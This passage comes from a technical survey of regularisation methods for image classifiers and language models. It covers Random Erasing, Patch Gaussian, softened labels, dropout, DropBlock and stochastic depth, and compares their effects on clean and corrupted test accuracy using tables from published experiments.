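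They also added regular wave patterns to the images, from broad to very fine, and measured the network's response. Cutout encouraged the early layers to use fine detail, which may help on clean images, but it did not make the predictions less sensitive to disturbances in that detail. Noise disturbs fine detail and blur removes it, so a network that relies more on fine detail could do worse on both. The Cutout network that Chun and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 did worse on corrupted images.

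### Random Erasing in a larger comparison

Siedel and colleagues provide the most careful recent test of Random Erasing on corrupted images. They trained a 28-layer wide residual network (WideResNet-28-4) for 300 passes through the data, with a dropout rate of 0.3 throughout. The corruption score averages accuracy over 19 corruptions, which are the usual 15 and the four extra ones. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over five runs, with standard deviations:

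| Dataset | Test images | No erasing | Random Erasing | TrivialAugment | TrivialAugment and Random Erasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Clean | 93.92 ± 0.11 | 94.86 ± 0.13 | 96.42 ± 0.07 | 96.56 ± 0.19 |
| CIFAR-10 | Corrupted | 72.98 ± 0.24 | 74.19 ± 0.29 | 86.78 ± 0.14 | 87.48 ± 0.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | Clean | 73.87 ± 0.33 | 75.69 ± 0.25 | 80.41 ± 0.14 | 80.68 ± 0.14 |
| CIFAR-100 | Corrupted | 45.52 ± 0.61 | 47.77 ± 0.48 | 63.97 ± 0.46 | 64.39 ± 0.61 |
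| TinyImageNet | Clean | 58.83 ± 0.34 | 60.52 ± 0.29 | 65.35 ± 0.42 | 66.25 ± 0.47 |
| TinyImageNet | Corrupted | 22.29 ± 0.69 | 20.83 ± 0.73 | 31.68 ± 1.33 | 31.40 ± 1.70 |

With five runs in each group, the standard error of a difference is $\sqrt{(s_1^2 + s_2^2)/5}$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two groups' standard deviations. Differences below about two standard errors could easily be chance. Used alone, Random Erasing raised corruption accuracy by 1.21 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.25 on CIFAR-100, about seven standard errors each. It lowered accuracy on TinyImageNet by 1.46 points, about three standard errors, so that loss is probably real too. Adding it to TrivialAugment raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.70 points, about 3.5 standard errors, but the changes on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet are too small to tell from chance.

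On both CIFAR datasets, Random Erasing alone raised clean accuracy almost as much as corruption accuracy, so the clear gains on corrupted images could come mostly from a network that is better in general. Siedel and colleagues also filled the rectangles with random noise, which may have helped a little with the noisy test images.

On TinyImageNet, accuracy rose by 1.7 points on clean images but fell on corrupted ones. Siedel and colleagues had tuned the erasing on CIFAR-100 and reused those settings for TinyImageNet, so a different strength might have avoided the drop.

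### Adding noise as well

Patch Gaussian, which Lopes and colleagues proposed, adds noise to a square of the image instead of covering it. Siedel and colleagues compared it with noise over the whole image. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then corruption accuracy, in per cent:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise everywhere | 91.66, 83.29 | 68.85, 57.19 | 57.71, 23.86 |
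| Patch Gaussian | 94.32, 81.37 | 73.71, 55.33 | 58.34, 23.17 |
| TrivialAugment, noise everywhere | 95.52, 90.97 | 77.30, 68.09 | 64.85, 34.91 |
| TrivialAugment, Patch Gaussian | 96.32, 90.96 | 79.56, 68.79 | 65.56, 32.21 |

On the CIFAR datasets, both kinds of noise improved corruption accuracy far more than erasing did. Noise over the whole image lowered clean accuracy by 5 points on CIFAR-100, while Patch Gaussian barely changed it. On TinyImageNet the gains were small or uncertain.

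The test includes several types of noise, which explains some of the benefit. On the corruptions other than noise, Lopes and colleagues found that Patch Gaussian lowered the average error on ImageNet from 76.3% to 73.6% of AlexNet's. But little of its benefit carried over to the less familiar corruptions that Mintun and colleagues tested.

Siedel and colleagues also combined TrivialAugment with random crops, Random Erasing and Patch Gaussian. Accuracy on corrupted images rose by 4.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.5 on CIFAR-100, about as much as with only TrivialAugment and Patch Gaussian.

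### Lowering the label's confidence

An image with 80% of its area missing may no longer show the object, yet ordinary Random Erasing still demands full confidence in the label. The network can then lower its loss only by learning from the background or memorising the image. Siedel and colleagues therefore reduced the target for the correct class as the erased share $\phi$ grew:

$$q(\phi) = 1 - \phi^2\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{K}\right)$$

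where $K$ is the number of classes, and the other classes share the rest equally. With 100 classes, the target is 0.99 when 10% of the image is missing, 0.91 at 30%, 0.75 at 50% and 0.37 at 80%. It falls with the square of the area because people still recognise objects well under mild occlusion and do much worse once most of the object has gone.

On CIFAR-100, Siedel and colleagues got higher clean accuracy with softened labels than with ordinary ones at every combination of erasing probability and maximum area they tried. The advantage was modest when they erased a quarter of the images and grew as they erased more often and over larger areas. With the best settings for each kind of label, clean accuracy was 76.21% with softened labels and 75.69% with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10 the difference was only 0.12 points, and on TinyImageNet softening lowered accuracy by 0.47 points. Softening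 hardly changed corruption accuracy on any of the three datasets.

Softening the erasing labels helped less when erasing was combined with TrivialAugment, changing clean accuracy by 0.2 points or less on every dataset.

They also softened the labels for TrivialAugment's own transformations, setting the confidence from human recognition data, another network's accuracy or simple formulas. Softening helped when they trained with one transformation at a time, but as they added more, the gain became a loss, particularly on corrupted images. With the full set, the formula used for erasing lowered corruption accuracy from 62.55% to 60.01% on CIFAR-100 and from 31.02% to 26.42% on TinyImageNet.

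Siedel and colleagues suggest that a varied mix of transformations already regularises the network enough. Setting the target confidence too low for heavily altered images may also stop the network from learning that the alterations don't change the class. When several softened augmentations apply to the same image, their confidences multiply, so three values of 0.8 give a target of only 0.51.

Softened random crops had a similar drawback. They raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 76.58% to 78.01% but lowered corruption accuracy from 46.10% to 43.49%. Softened labels are therefore most worth trying when erasing or cropping is the main augmentation and clean accuracy matters more than corruption robustness.

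### Choosing the area and probability

Zhong and colleagues' settings are a reasonable starting point for photographs in which the object fills much of the frame. The exact values mattered little on CIFAR-10, where probabilities and maximum areas between 20% and 80% gave an average error of 4.48%, close to the best result of 4.31%. For object detection and for recognising the same person across cameras, Zhong and colleagues lowered the maximum area to 20%.

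Cutout and Random Erasing need more caution on images with small, decisive details. *AGVBench* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared augmentations for identifying people by the veins in their hands. On one palm-vein dataset, Cutout and Random Erasing lowered accuracy in nine of ten comparisons across five networks. Random Erasing reduced the accuracy of an 18-layer residual network from 71.45% to 62.73%. This dataset is an extreme case, because even simple flips reduced accuracy on it.

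Several signs suggest that erasing is too strong:

- People can't recognise the object in many of the erased training images. *IPF-RDA* (2025) warns that random deletion can remove the whole object.
- Clean validation accuracy is below that of a network trained without erasing. DeVries and Taylor saw accuracy rise with the size of the square, peak, and eventually fall below this baseline.
- The network does poorly even on its own training images when they are whole, which means that it is underfitting.
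- Accuracy on corrupted images falls while clean accuracy rises, as on TinyImageNet.

The maximum erased area is worth tuning before the probability of erasing, because it determines whether the label still fits the picture. If the best area is small, erasing more often may be safer than erasing more at once. The validation images should include some with realistic obstacles, and the settings need rechecking for each new dataset.

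On ImageNet, even well-chosen erasing may not improve clean accuracy. *Occlusions for Effective Data Augmentation in Image Classification* (2019) reports a gain only with batch augmentation, which puts several altered copies of the same image in each batch. Yun and colleagues got a small gain from Cutout alone, but they trained for 300 passes through the data, while Lopes and colleagues trained for 90 in their experiment.

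## Switching off units at random: dropout

Dropout sets randomly chosen units to zero, which hides part of what the network has computed from an image, whereas erasing hides part of the image itself. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced the method in 2012, and it soon became a standard part of image classifiers. Large models now use less of it or none, and few experiments have tested whether it improves robustness to image corruptions.

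### What happens to one unit

Training with a drop rate of $r$ works as follows:

1. For each training image, drop each unit in the chosen layer with probability $r$, independently of the others.
2. Set the outputs of the dropped units to zero and multiply the remaining outputs by $1/(1-r)$.
3. Compute the loss and update the weights as usual. A dropped unit has no effect on the prediction, so the weights leading into it learn nothing from that image.
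4. Draw a new selection next time.

At test time every unit is active and nothing needs rescaling, because step 2 has already kept the average output the same. If a unit's normal output is $a$ and its output with dropout is $\tilde{a}$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde{a}] = (1-r)\cdot\frac{a}{1-r} = a, \qquad \text{Var}(\tilde{a}) = \frac{r}{1-r}\,a^2$$

For a unit whose normal output is 2, this gives:

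| Drop rate | Output if kept | Mean | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.22 | 2 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Raising the drop rate from 0.1 to 0.5 multiplies the variance by nine. But the next layer usually adds up many units, and much of their noise cancels out. At a drop rate of 0.5, the average of 100 such units has a standard deviation of only 0.2.

### Three explanations

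The original explanation is that dropout prevents co-adaptation, in which units come to depend on one another. One unit might learn to correct another's mistakes on the training images, a correction that may not work on new images. Because dropout often switches units off, each has to be useful by itself.

Some indirect evidence comes from language models. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) trained models with and without dropout, then tried to replace facts the models had learned. One editing method succeeded more often on the model trained without dropout, and another worked about equally well on both. Liu and colleagues suggest that dropout makes a network store several independent copies of a fact, so an edit may miss some of them. That would fit the co-adaptation explanation, but they did not locate such copies.

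Another explanation treats dropout as training many networks at once. A layer of 20 units has $2^{20}$, or about a million, possible selections of active units, and each selection is a smaller network that shares its weights with the others. At test time, the full network acts as an average of them, exactly if it is linear but only approximately if it contains nonlinear functions. For example, a ReLU unit that receives 2 from one unit and −3 from another outputs 0 in the full network. During training with a drop rate of 0.5, the inputs that are kept are doubled, so the unit receives 4 alone, −6 alone, both or neither, each a quarter of the time. Its outputs are then 4, 0, 0 and 0, which average 1 rather than 0.

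The third explanation is that dropout penalises large weights, and linear regression shows this exactly. Let the prediction be $\sum_j w_j x_j$, and apply dropout to the inputs by multiplying each $x_j$ by $m_j$, which is either 0 or $1/(1-r)$. The average prediction is unchanged, so the expected squared error is the usual squared error plus the variance of the prediction:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(y - \sum_j w_j m_j x_j\big)^2\Big] = \big(y - \sum_j w_j x_j\big)^2 + \frac{r}{1-r}\sum_j w_j^2 x_j^2$$

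Averaged over the training data, dropout's penalty on each squared weight is proportional to the average of $x_j^2$. Ridge regression penalises all squared weights equally, so its result changes if someone records a length in centimetres instead of metres. This change of units makes the input 100 times larger and the weight 100 times smaller, so the dropout penalty stays the same.

This penalty also encourages the model to spread its weight over several inputs. Suppose two inputs always equal 1. The weights (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) give the same prediction, but at a drop rate of 0.5 the penalty is 1 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second. In this simple case, the penalty discourages reliance on a single input, much as the co-adaptation explanation predicts.

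### What changes in wide networks

The penalty may matter much less in a wide network. *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime* (Chizat, Marion and Yesbay, 2025) separates dropout's effect on the gradient into an average part, which acts as the penalty, and random noise around that average. It then works out how each part changes as the number of units $n$ grows.

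In their model, the output is the average of the units' contributions. The noise in this average shrinks as the network widens, and the penalty is proportional to

$$\frac{r}{(1-r)\,n}$$

With 1,000 units and a drop rate of 0.5, this factor is only 0.001. Keeping the penalty from vanishing as the network grows would require dropping so many units that only a limited number stayed active at each step. But rescaling by $1/(1-r)$ also enlarges the active units' updates, so the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, would have to shrink proportionally as the network widens. Chizat and colleagues consider such small learning rates impractical. Anyone who wants the penalty could instead add it directly to the loss.

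In the wide limit, at ordinary learning rates, dropout hardly changes the predictions during training, but it still decides which units learn at each step. At a drop rate of 0.5, a unit moves on half of the steps and twice as far each time. This is equivalent to computing the gradient for the full network and then randomly discarding parts of it. Chizat and colleagues argue that this lets some features take larger steps than training would otherwise tolerate.

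The proofs assume two-layer networks, squared error and bounded, smooth units, so they do not establish why dropout helps deep classifiers. They do cast doubt on explanations that rely entirely on the penalty. The theory does not show whether the random updates improve accuracy on new images, and it does not cover corrupted images.

In very narrow, deep networks, dropout can also remove every unit in a layer, which leaves no path from the input to the output. In a fully connected network with $L$ hidden layers of $W$ units, the probability that at least one path remains is $(1-r^W)^L$. With 20 layers of four units and a drop rate of $r = 0.5$, that is only 28%, so on most training steps the prediction does not depend on the image. With 100 units per layer, the problem practically disappears. Devlin and Sanders (2025), in *Dropout Neural Network Training Viewed from a Percolation Perspective*,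 proved that such breaks can slow training severely in networks that are deep but not wide enough. They stress that nobody has shown this to happen in practical networks.

### Convolutional layers and DropBlock

A convolutional layer applies each of its small filters at every position in an image, producing a grid of activations called a feature map. Neighbouring activations are often similar because they come from overlapping parts of the image. If dropout removes one, its neighbours still carry most of the same information. At a drop rate of 0.5, the chance of losing all nine activations in a 3 by 3 area is one in 512. Hiding scattered pixels has the same weakness, and it increased the error in the Random Erasing experiments.

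*DropCluster* (2020) reports only a small gain from plain dropout in a convolutional network. The best drop rate, 0.4, raised accuracy on TinyImageNet from 64.69% to 64.93%, averaged over four starting points. The share of images with the correct class among the top five predictions rose from 83.49% to 84.49%.

DropBlock removes a whole square of a feature map instead of scattered activations. The next layer then loses everything the map contained about that area, much as if Cutout had covered part of the image. DropBlock can be applied in any convolutional layer, so it can also hide features that the network has built from several parts of the object.

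DropBlock does not always improve accuracy. Ziran Liu (2026), in *Variational Kernel Design for Internal Noise*, applied it to the last stage of a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet. With one long run per method, final accuracy was 76.35% without DropBlock and 75.21% with it. In a shorter experiment with three runs per method, both averaged 76.5%. These tests used only one drop rate, 0.1, and one place in the network, so other settings might do better.

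### The clash with batch normalisation

Most convolutional classifiers use batch normalisation, which rescales a unit's values to a standard mean and variance. During training it computes the mean and variance from the current batch, and at test time it uses averages stored during training. If dropout comes before batch normalisation, the stored variances include dropout noise that is absent at test time.

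Take a unit whose values have a mean of 1 and a variance of 1 across images. The average of its squared values is 2, so with dropout the variance becomes

$$1 + \frac{r}{1-r}\cdot 2$$

The stored variance is 1.22 at a drop rate of 0.1 and 3 at 0.5. At test time the true variance is 1 again, but batch normalisation still divides by the square root of the stored variance. The spread of the normalised signal is therefore 10% too small at the lower drop rate and 42% at the higher, so later layers receive signals on a scale they did not see in training.

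Dropout's rescaling corrects only the mean, so the variances that batch normalisation stores during training can be wrong at test time. One solution is to put dropout after the last batch normalisation layer, usually just before the final scores. Another is to recompute the stored means and variances after training, with dropout switched off. Vision transformers normally avoid the problem because they use layer normalisation, which computes its mean and variance from the current image both in training and at test time.

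### A comparison on ten small problems

In the comparison by Opperman and colleagues, the two datasets on which dropout helped were both tables of numbers. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of a model's predictions for a class that are correct with the share of that class's examples that it finds. A perfect score is 1. Here are those two datasets and the five image datasets:

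| Dataset | F1 without regularisation | F1 with dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Liver disease records | 0.911 | 0.925 |
| Telescope measurements | 0.861 | 0.867 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.740 | 0.477 |
| Fashion MNIST (items of clothing) | 0.810 | 0.644 |
| Bean leaf diseases | 0.561 | 0.470 |
| Types of ball | 0.224 | 0.099 |
| Brands of shoe | 0.518 | 0.516 |

The losses on images are so large that the settings probably caused them. Opperman and colleagues chose the network's size, learning rate and training length without any regularisation, then tuned the drop rates for that network. A network just large enough for its task may underfit when many of its units are missing. A larger network, or one trained for longer, might have benefited from dropout.

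The tuning may also have gone wrong. The search could choose rates at or near zero, so well-tuned dropout should have performed about as well as no dropout, but on CIFAR-10 it chose rates of 0.3 to 0.5 for five layers. The search also selected settings by their loss, while the table gives F1. In the convolutional layers, dropout removed whole feature maps, which is a harsher change than removing single activations.

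The experiment therefore shows that badly chosen dropout can do serious damage, but it provides little evidence about dropout in a large, well-tuned classifier. All the test data were unaltered, so the scores measure generalisation rather than robustness. Opperman and colleagues tested batch normalisation separately from dropout, so they did not measure the clash between the two.

### Transformers and dropout for part of the training

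In a vision transformer, dropout can act on the attention weights that connect parts of the image, or on the ordinary layers that follow. The original vision transformer used a drop rate of 0.1 when trained on ImageNet. DeiT omitted dropout and used stochastic depth and strong data augmentation instead.

*Dropout Reduces Underfitting* (2023) proposed using dropout for only part of training. Early dropout is on at the start and off later, and is meant for networks that underfit. The proposed explanation is that gradients from different batches often point in different directions, and dropout early in training makes them point in more similar directions. Late dropout is switched on only later in training and is meant for networks that overfit.

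Later results for language models do not support early dropout as a general rule. Liu and colleagues used it for the first 35% of training and got worse models than with no dropout. Late dropout has worked better. *To Repeat or Not To Repeat* (2023) describes a language model trained on repeated text for about 524,000 steps. Adding dropout at a rate of 0.1 after the first 32,000 steps worked about as well as using it from the start, and the model did better early in training than it did with dropout from the start.

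### Text seen once and text seen many times

Language models let researchers test dropout with and without repeated data. When a model is trained on each text only once, there is little overfitting to prevent, so dropout mostly adds noise.

Liu and colleagues tested this with BERT, which fills in missing words, and with two Pythia models, which predict the next word and have 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters. They trained BERT on a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and compared drop rates between 0 and 0.3 across the experiments. The models trained without dropout had lower loss on held-out text. Without dropout, the Pythia models also did better on a test of 67 grammatical phenomena, and BERT did better at answering questions about a text but only marginally better at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

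The harm grew with the drop rate. In a test with three runs per rate, the larger Pythia model learned more slowly and less steadily at a rate of 0.15 than without dropout, and the gap was wider at 0.3. Liu and colleagues turned dropout on for every model when they later adapted BERT to particular tasks, because that stage repeated its examples. Their results therefore apply only to the first stage of training, and their largest model was small by current standards.

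*To Repeat or Not To Repeat* found that dropout alone greatly reduced the damage from repeating the training text, and that adding stochastic depth, label smoothing or weight decay brought no further improvement.

In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the repetition of training text in dense and mixture-of-experts language models. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. The researchers kept the total amount of training text fixed and varied how much of it was unique. Their smallest models trained on 1.6 billion tokens in total, so 32 repetitions left 50 million unique tokens.

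The dense models got slightly worse at eight repetitions of the training text and much worse beyond 64. The mixture-of-experts models were already worse at four, and by 32 they had lost their advantage over the dense models. Each expert soon receives a small, nearly fixed set of tokens, which may make memorising easier. With enough dropout, the mixture-of-experts models could outperform dense models even at 64 repetitions, but no regularisation method fully made up for the shortage of text.

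Another kind of random change follows the same pattern. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) reports an experiment that randomly varied how words were split into tokens, a method called BPE-dropout. It leaves all units active, so it is closer to data augmentation than to ordinary dropout. Compared with always splitting words the same way, it changed the loss on new text as follows:

| Passes through the data | Change in loss (bits per byte) |
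|---|---|
| 1 | +0.021 |
| 4 | +0.010 |
| 8 | −0.022 |
| 16 | −0.154 |

However, more regularisation does not make it safe to repeat the training data indefinitely. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) describes a language model trained further on a small collection of mathematical text. Its accuracy rose for about 50 passes and then fell sharply. The paper proposes dropping tokens according to how predictable they are, because uniform regularisation treats easy and hard tokens alike.

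In Hernández-García and König's experiments, adding dropout and weight decay to simple augmentation gave no improvement on average. This may be because augmentation changes each photograph every time the classifier sees it, removing the exact repetition that might otherwise favour dropout.

### Does dropout improve corruption robustness?

Dropout trains a network to work without some of its units, which could also make it more robust when noise or blur in an image disrupts them. But dropout removes units independently, whereas a corruption can change nearly all of them at once and in related ways.

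The most direct test comes from Ziran Liu's ImageNet experiment. He trained 50-layer residual networks three times with each method and tested them on seven of the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, at all five severities. The seven include noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression but no weather effects. The table gives averages and standard deviations in per cent:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Clean ECE | Corrupted accuracy | Corrupted ECE |
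|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 76.5 ± 0.1 | 3.0 ± 0.1 | 38.2 ± 0.3 | 10.5 ± 0.2 |
| Dropout, rate 0.1 | 76.4 ± 0.1 | 3.3 ± 0.1 | 38.4 ± 0.3 | 8.4 ± 0.1 |
| DropBlock, rate 0.1 | 76.5 ± 0.0 | 3.2 ± 0.0 | 39.0 ± 0.9 | 9.3 ± 0.4 |
| Gaussian Chaos Noise | 76.4 ± 0.1 | 2.0 ± 0.1 | 38.3 ± 0.5 | 5.6 ± 0.5 |

Dropout raised accuracy on corrupted images by 0.2 points, less than one standard error of the difference. DropBlock's gain of 0.8 points is about 1.5 standard errors, so it could also be chance. Dropout improved calibration much more clearly, lowering the ECE on corrupted images by 2.1 points, although it slightly raised the ECE on clean ones. Perhaps dropout made the network less confident in general, which helps when corruption has made it overconfident.

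Liu's own method, Gaussian Chaos Noise, multiplies the feature maps by a smooth random pattern that never reaches zero, and it improved calibration more than dropout did. He argues that dropout is too crude for the last layers because it can delete the strongest activation as easily as the weakest. He used the same untuned drop rate throughout his comparison, so dropout might do better at another rate.

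In a smaller experiment on photographs of pet breeds, dropout worsened calibration, raising the ECE from 3.3% to 5.0%, and lowered accuracy from 90.1% to 89.6%. These photographs were clean, so the result does not contradict dropout's calibration benefit on corrupted ImageNet images, but it is a reason to measure calibration again for each dataset.

Other experiments tested methods related to dropout. InfoDrop, the method in *Informative Dropout for Robust Representation Learning* (2020), is more likely to drop units that respond to repetitive texture, so that the network relies more on shape. It improved accuracy on most kinds of corruption, but only at severity 1, the mildest level. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) used CIFAR-10-C to test a method that removes random pixels from the input, which is closer to erasing than to dropping hidden units.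 Neither experiment shows the effect of ordinary dropout. Siedel and colleagues' larger comparison of augmentations doesn't show it either, because every network in it used a drop rate of 0.3.

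## Skipping whole blocks at random: stochastic depth

Dropout often does little for networks with batch normalisation. Huang and colleagues tried several dropout rates on a 110-layer residual network for CIFAR-10 and saw practically no improvement. Stochastic depth skips whole residual blocks instead, which makes the network shorter at each training step.

### What happens to one block

A residual block adds a change $F(x)$ to its input $x$. For a block with drop rate $r$, training works as follows:

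1. Draw $b$, which is 0 with probability $r$ and 1 otherwise.
2. Compute $y = x + b\,F(x)$. If $b$ is 0, the block just passes $x$ along.
3. Update the weights as usual. The weights of a skipped block receive no gradient and stay as they are.
4. Draw again at the next step.

At test time every block runs, and the original method shrinks each block's change to match its average in training:

$$y = x + (1-r)\,F(x)$$

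The algorithm in *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (Müller, Rögelein and Stache, 2026) does the rescaling during training instead, as with dropout, by dividing the change by $1-r$ whenever the block is active. Here are both versions for an input of 3, a change of 1 and a drop rate of 0.2:

| Rescaling | Output if skipped | Output if kept | Average in training | Output at test time |
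|---|---|---|---|---|
| At test time | 3 | 4 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| During training | 3 | 4.25 | 4 | 4 |

The two versions are equivalent because training can adjust the weights in $F$ to either scale. But weights trained with one version do not fit code written for the other. At a drop rate of 0.5, combining them would double or halve what the block adds.

### One draw per batch or one per image

Huang and colleagues randomly chose which blocks to skip once per batch, so all 128 images went through the same shortened network. DropPath, a version common in vision transformers, chooses separately for each image. At a drop rate of 0.25, a block processes about 96 of the 128 images and the rest bypass it. Each gradient step averages over many shortened networks instead of using one, which should make the gradient less noisy.

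With one draw per batch, the computer can leave out a skipped block. With one draw per image, simple code runs the block on every image and multiplies some of the results by zero, which saves no computation. In *LayerSkip*, Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) took the skipped examples out of the batch, ran the layer on the rest and put the batch back together. They also gave every processor the same random seed, so that all of them skipped the same number of examples.

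### The linear schedule

Early blocks extract simple features that later blocks build on, so Huang and colleagues skipped them less often. In their linear schedule, block $l$ of $L$ has the drop rate

$$r_l = \frac{l}{L}\, r_L$$

Their 110-layer network has 54 blocks, and they set the last drop rate, $r_L$, to 0.5. The first block's drop rate is then just under 1%, and the 27th block's is 25%. The average number of active blocks is

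$$\sum_{l=1}^{54}\left(1 - \frac{l}{108}\right) = 54 - 13.75 = 40.25$$

The standard deviation is about 3, so most steps use between 34 and 46 blocks. All 54 are active about once in 22 million steps. This training run had fewer than 200,000 steps, so it almost certainly never used the complete network.

Skipping a quarter of the blocks should save about a quarter of the computation. This is consistent with the measured training time on CIFAR-10, which fell from 20 hours and 42 minutes to 15 hours and 7 minutes. With a drop rate of 0.8 in the last block, training was 40% faster and the error was the same as without skipping.

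When the last block was dropped with probability 0.5, the error fell from 6.41% to 5.25% on CIFAR-10 and from 27.76% or 27.22% (the paper gives both figures) to 24.98% on CIFAR-100. The benefit was larger for a 1,202-layer network, whose CIFAR-10 error fell from 6.67% to 4.91%. But on ImageNet, after 120 passes through the data, a 152-layer network had a slightly higher error with stochastic depth (21.98%) than without it (21.78%). Huang and colleagues suggested that ImageNet is complex enough to need the full capacity of a network that size.

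### Why it may help

The gradient must pass back through all the later blocks to reach an early one, and it can shrink on the way. Skipping blocks shortens the route. Huang and colleagues measured the gradient in the first block on CIFAR-10 and found that it was larger throughout training with stochastic depth. However, the shortcuts in ordinary residual networks already provide short routes. According to *On residual network depth* (2025), one established view is that relatively short paths dominate the gradients in these networks too.

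*Regularization in ResNet with Stochastic Depth* (Hayou and Ayed, 2021) considers the opposite danger, gradients that grow too large. In a very wide, untrained network of simple blocks, the squared gradient doubles with every block. With stochastic depth, it grows by a factor of only $2-r$, where $r$ is the drop rate. Over 50 blocks with a drop rate of 0.5, this makes the squared gradient smaller by a factor of $(2/1.5)^{50}$, or nearly two million. Whether gradients shrink or grow, this explanation predicts that deep networks benefit most, but it predicts little difference between schedules. With 30% of 50 blocks skipped on average, the average growth factor per block is 1.70 with a uniform schedule, where all blocks have the same drop rate, and 1.69 with a linear one.

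Another explanation is that stochastic depth, like dropout, trains many networks at once, here up to $2^{54}$ networks of various depths. *Leveraging Stochastic Depth Training for Adaptive Inference* (2025) reports that networks trained this way also tolerate skipped layers after deployment, which suggests that many of the shorter networks work on their own. If the benefit comes from varying the depth, the uniform schedule should be best, because it makes the number of active blocks vary most for a given average. But with 40 active blocks on average, the standard deviation is 3.2 for the uniform schedule and 3.0 for the linear one, so any advantage would probably be small.

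Hayou and Ayed also showed that the noise acts as a penalty. Approximately, the average loss with stochastic depth is

$$\bar{\ell} + \frac{1}{2L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} r_l(1-r_l)\, g_l$$

where $\bar{\ell}$ is the loss of the network with every block scaled to its average contribution. The term $g_l$ is large if removing block $l$ would change the output a lot in directions where the loss curves steeply. The penalty therefore discourages a network from relying heavily on any one block, much as dropout's penalty discourages reliance on a single input.

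In wide, untrained networks, $g_l$ is the same for every block on average, so a uniform schedule gives the strongest penalty for a given average depth. Hayou and Ayed expected the uniform schedule to help when most blocks stay active and overfitting is the main risk. When few blocks are active, they expected better results from an uneven schedule that more often keeps the blocks to which the loss is most sensitive. The derivation uses a second-order approximation and assumes that every block's output is multiplied by $1/\sqrt{L}$, which ordinary residual networks don't do.

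### Uniform or linear drop rates

Hayou and Ayed tested the schedules on a 110-layer network, with four runs per setting. The table gives average errors:

| Blocks skipped on average | CIFAR-10, uniform | CIFAR-10, linear | CIFAR-100, uniform | CIFAR-100, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4% | 6.4% | 26.5% | 26.5% |
| 10% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| 20% | 5.7% | 6.1% | 25.5% | 25.7% |
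| 30% | 5.9% | 6.4% | 25.8% | 27.3% |
| 40% | 6.3% | 7.5% | 26.5% | 30.9% |
| 50% | 6.8% | 9.1% | 28.4% | 36.5% |

The uniform schedule did at least as well in every row of the table. Huang and colleagues had found the linear one consistently better on CIFAR-10, but they compared schedules with the same drop rate in the last block. If that rate is 0.5, a uniform schedule skips half of the blocks on average and a linear one only a quarter. The linear schedule is also better in the table when compared this way, with an error of 6.1% to 6.4% for skipping 20% to 30% of the blocks, against 6.8% for uniform skipping of half. The linear schedule does badly in the bottom row because skipping 50% of the blocks on average requires a drop rate of 1 in the last block, which then never trains.

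The uneven schedule based on sensitivity did better than the uniform one when fewer than half of the blocks were active. With 70% of blocks skipped, its CIFAR-10 error was 7.0%, compared with 7.7% for the uniform schedule. Both are worse than no skipping, so the result is mainly useful to people who need to save computation.

*Going deeper with Image Transformers* (2021) reports that, for vision transformers, a uniform drop rate of 0.05 performed the same as a linear schedule rising to 0.1, which has the same average. Anyone copying a published drop rate needs to know which schedule it refers to, because a rate of 0.1 skips 10% of the blocks on average if it is uniform, but 5% if it is the maximum of a linear schedule.

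### Depth, model size and the drop rate

The best drop rate depends on how many blocks the network can spare. Yamada, Iwamura and colleagues (2018), in *ShakeDrop Regularization for Deep Residual Learning*, varied the depth and drop rate of residual networks on CIFAR-100, using the linear schedule:

| Last drop rate | Error, 20 layers | Error, 56 layers | Error, 110 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.8% | 28.4% | 27.4% |
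| 0.1 | 30.5% | 26.4% | 25.3% |
| 0.2 | 30.4% | 26.1% | 24.5% |
| 0.3 | 30.8% | 25.2% | 23.8% |
| 0.4 | 32.6% | 25.9% | 24.4% |
| 0.5 | 33.5% | 26.5% | 24.1% |

The 20-layer network has only nine blocks, and a drop rate that reaches 0.5 at the last block removes 2.5 of them on average. The network performed worse with this rate than with no skipping, while the same rate helped the 110-layer network considerably. Most of these figures seem to come from single runs, so small differences between neighbouring rates mean little.

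Recipes for newer networks also raise the drop rate with model size. *DeiT III* (2022) does this for vision transformers with 6 million to 632 million parameters, and *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) does it for ConvNeXt, a family of convolutional networks. Both papers also include models trained on a larger ImageNet collection with about 22,000 classes.

| Model size | DeiT III, ImageNet | DeiT III, larger collection | ConvNeXt, ImageNet | ConvNeXt, larger collection |
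|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Small | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Base | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Large | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Huge or extra large | 0.5 | 0.5 | not trained | 0.2 |

ConvNeXt's rates are much lower on the larger collection, where overfitting is less of a risk. Training there also lasted only 90 passes instead of 300, so the network saw each image less often. We can't tell from the recipes how much each difference accounts for the lower rates. The small ConvNeXt uses a rate of 0.4 and the small transformer uses no stochastic depth, so a rate from one architecture is a poor guide for another.

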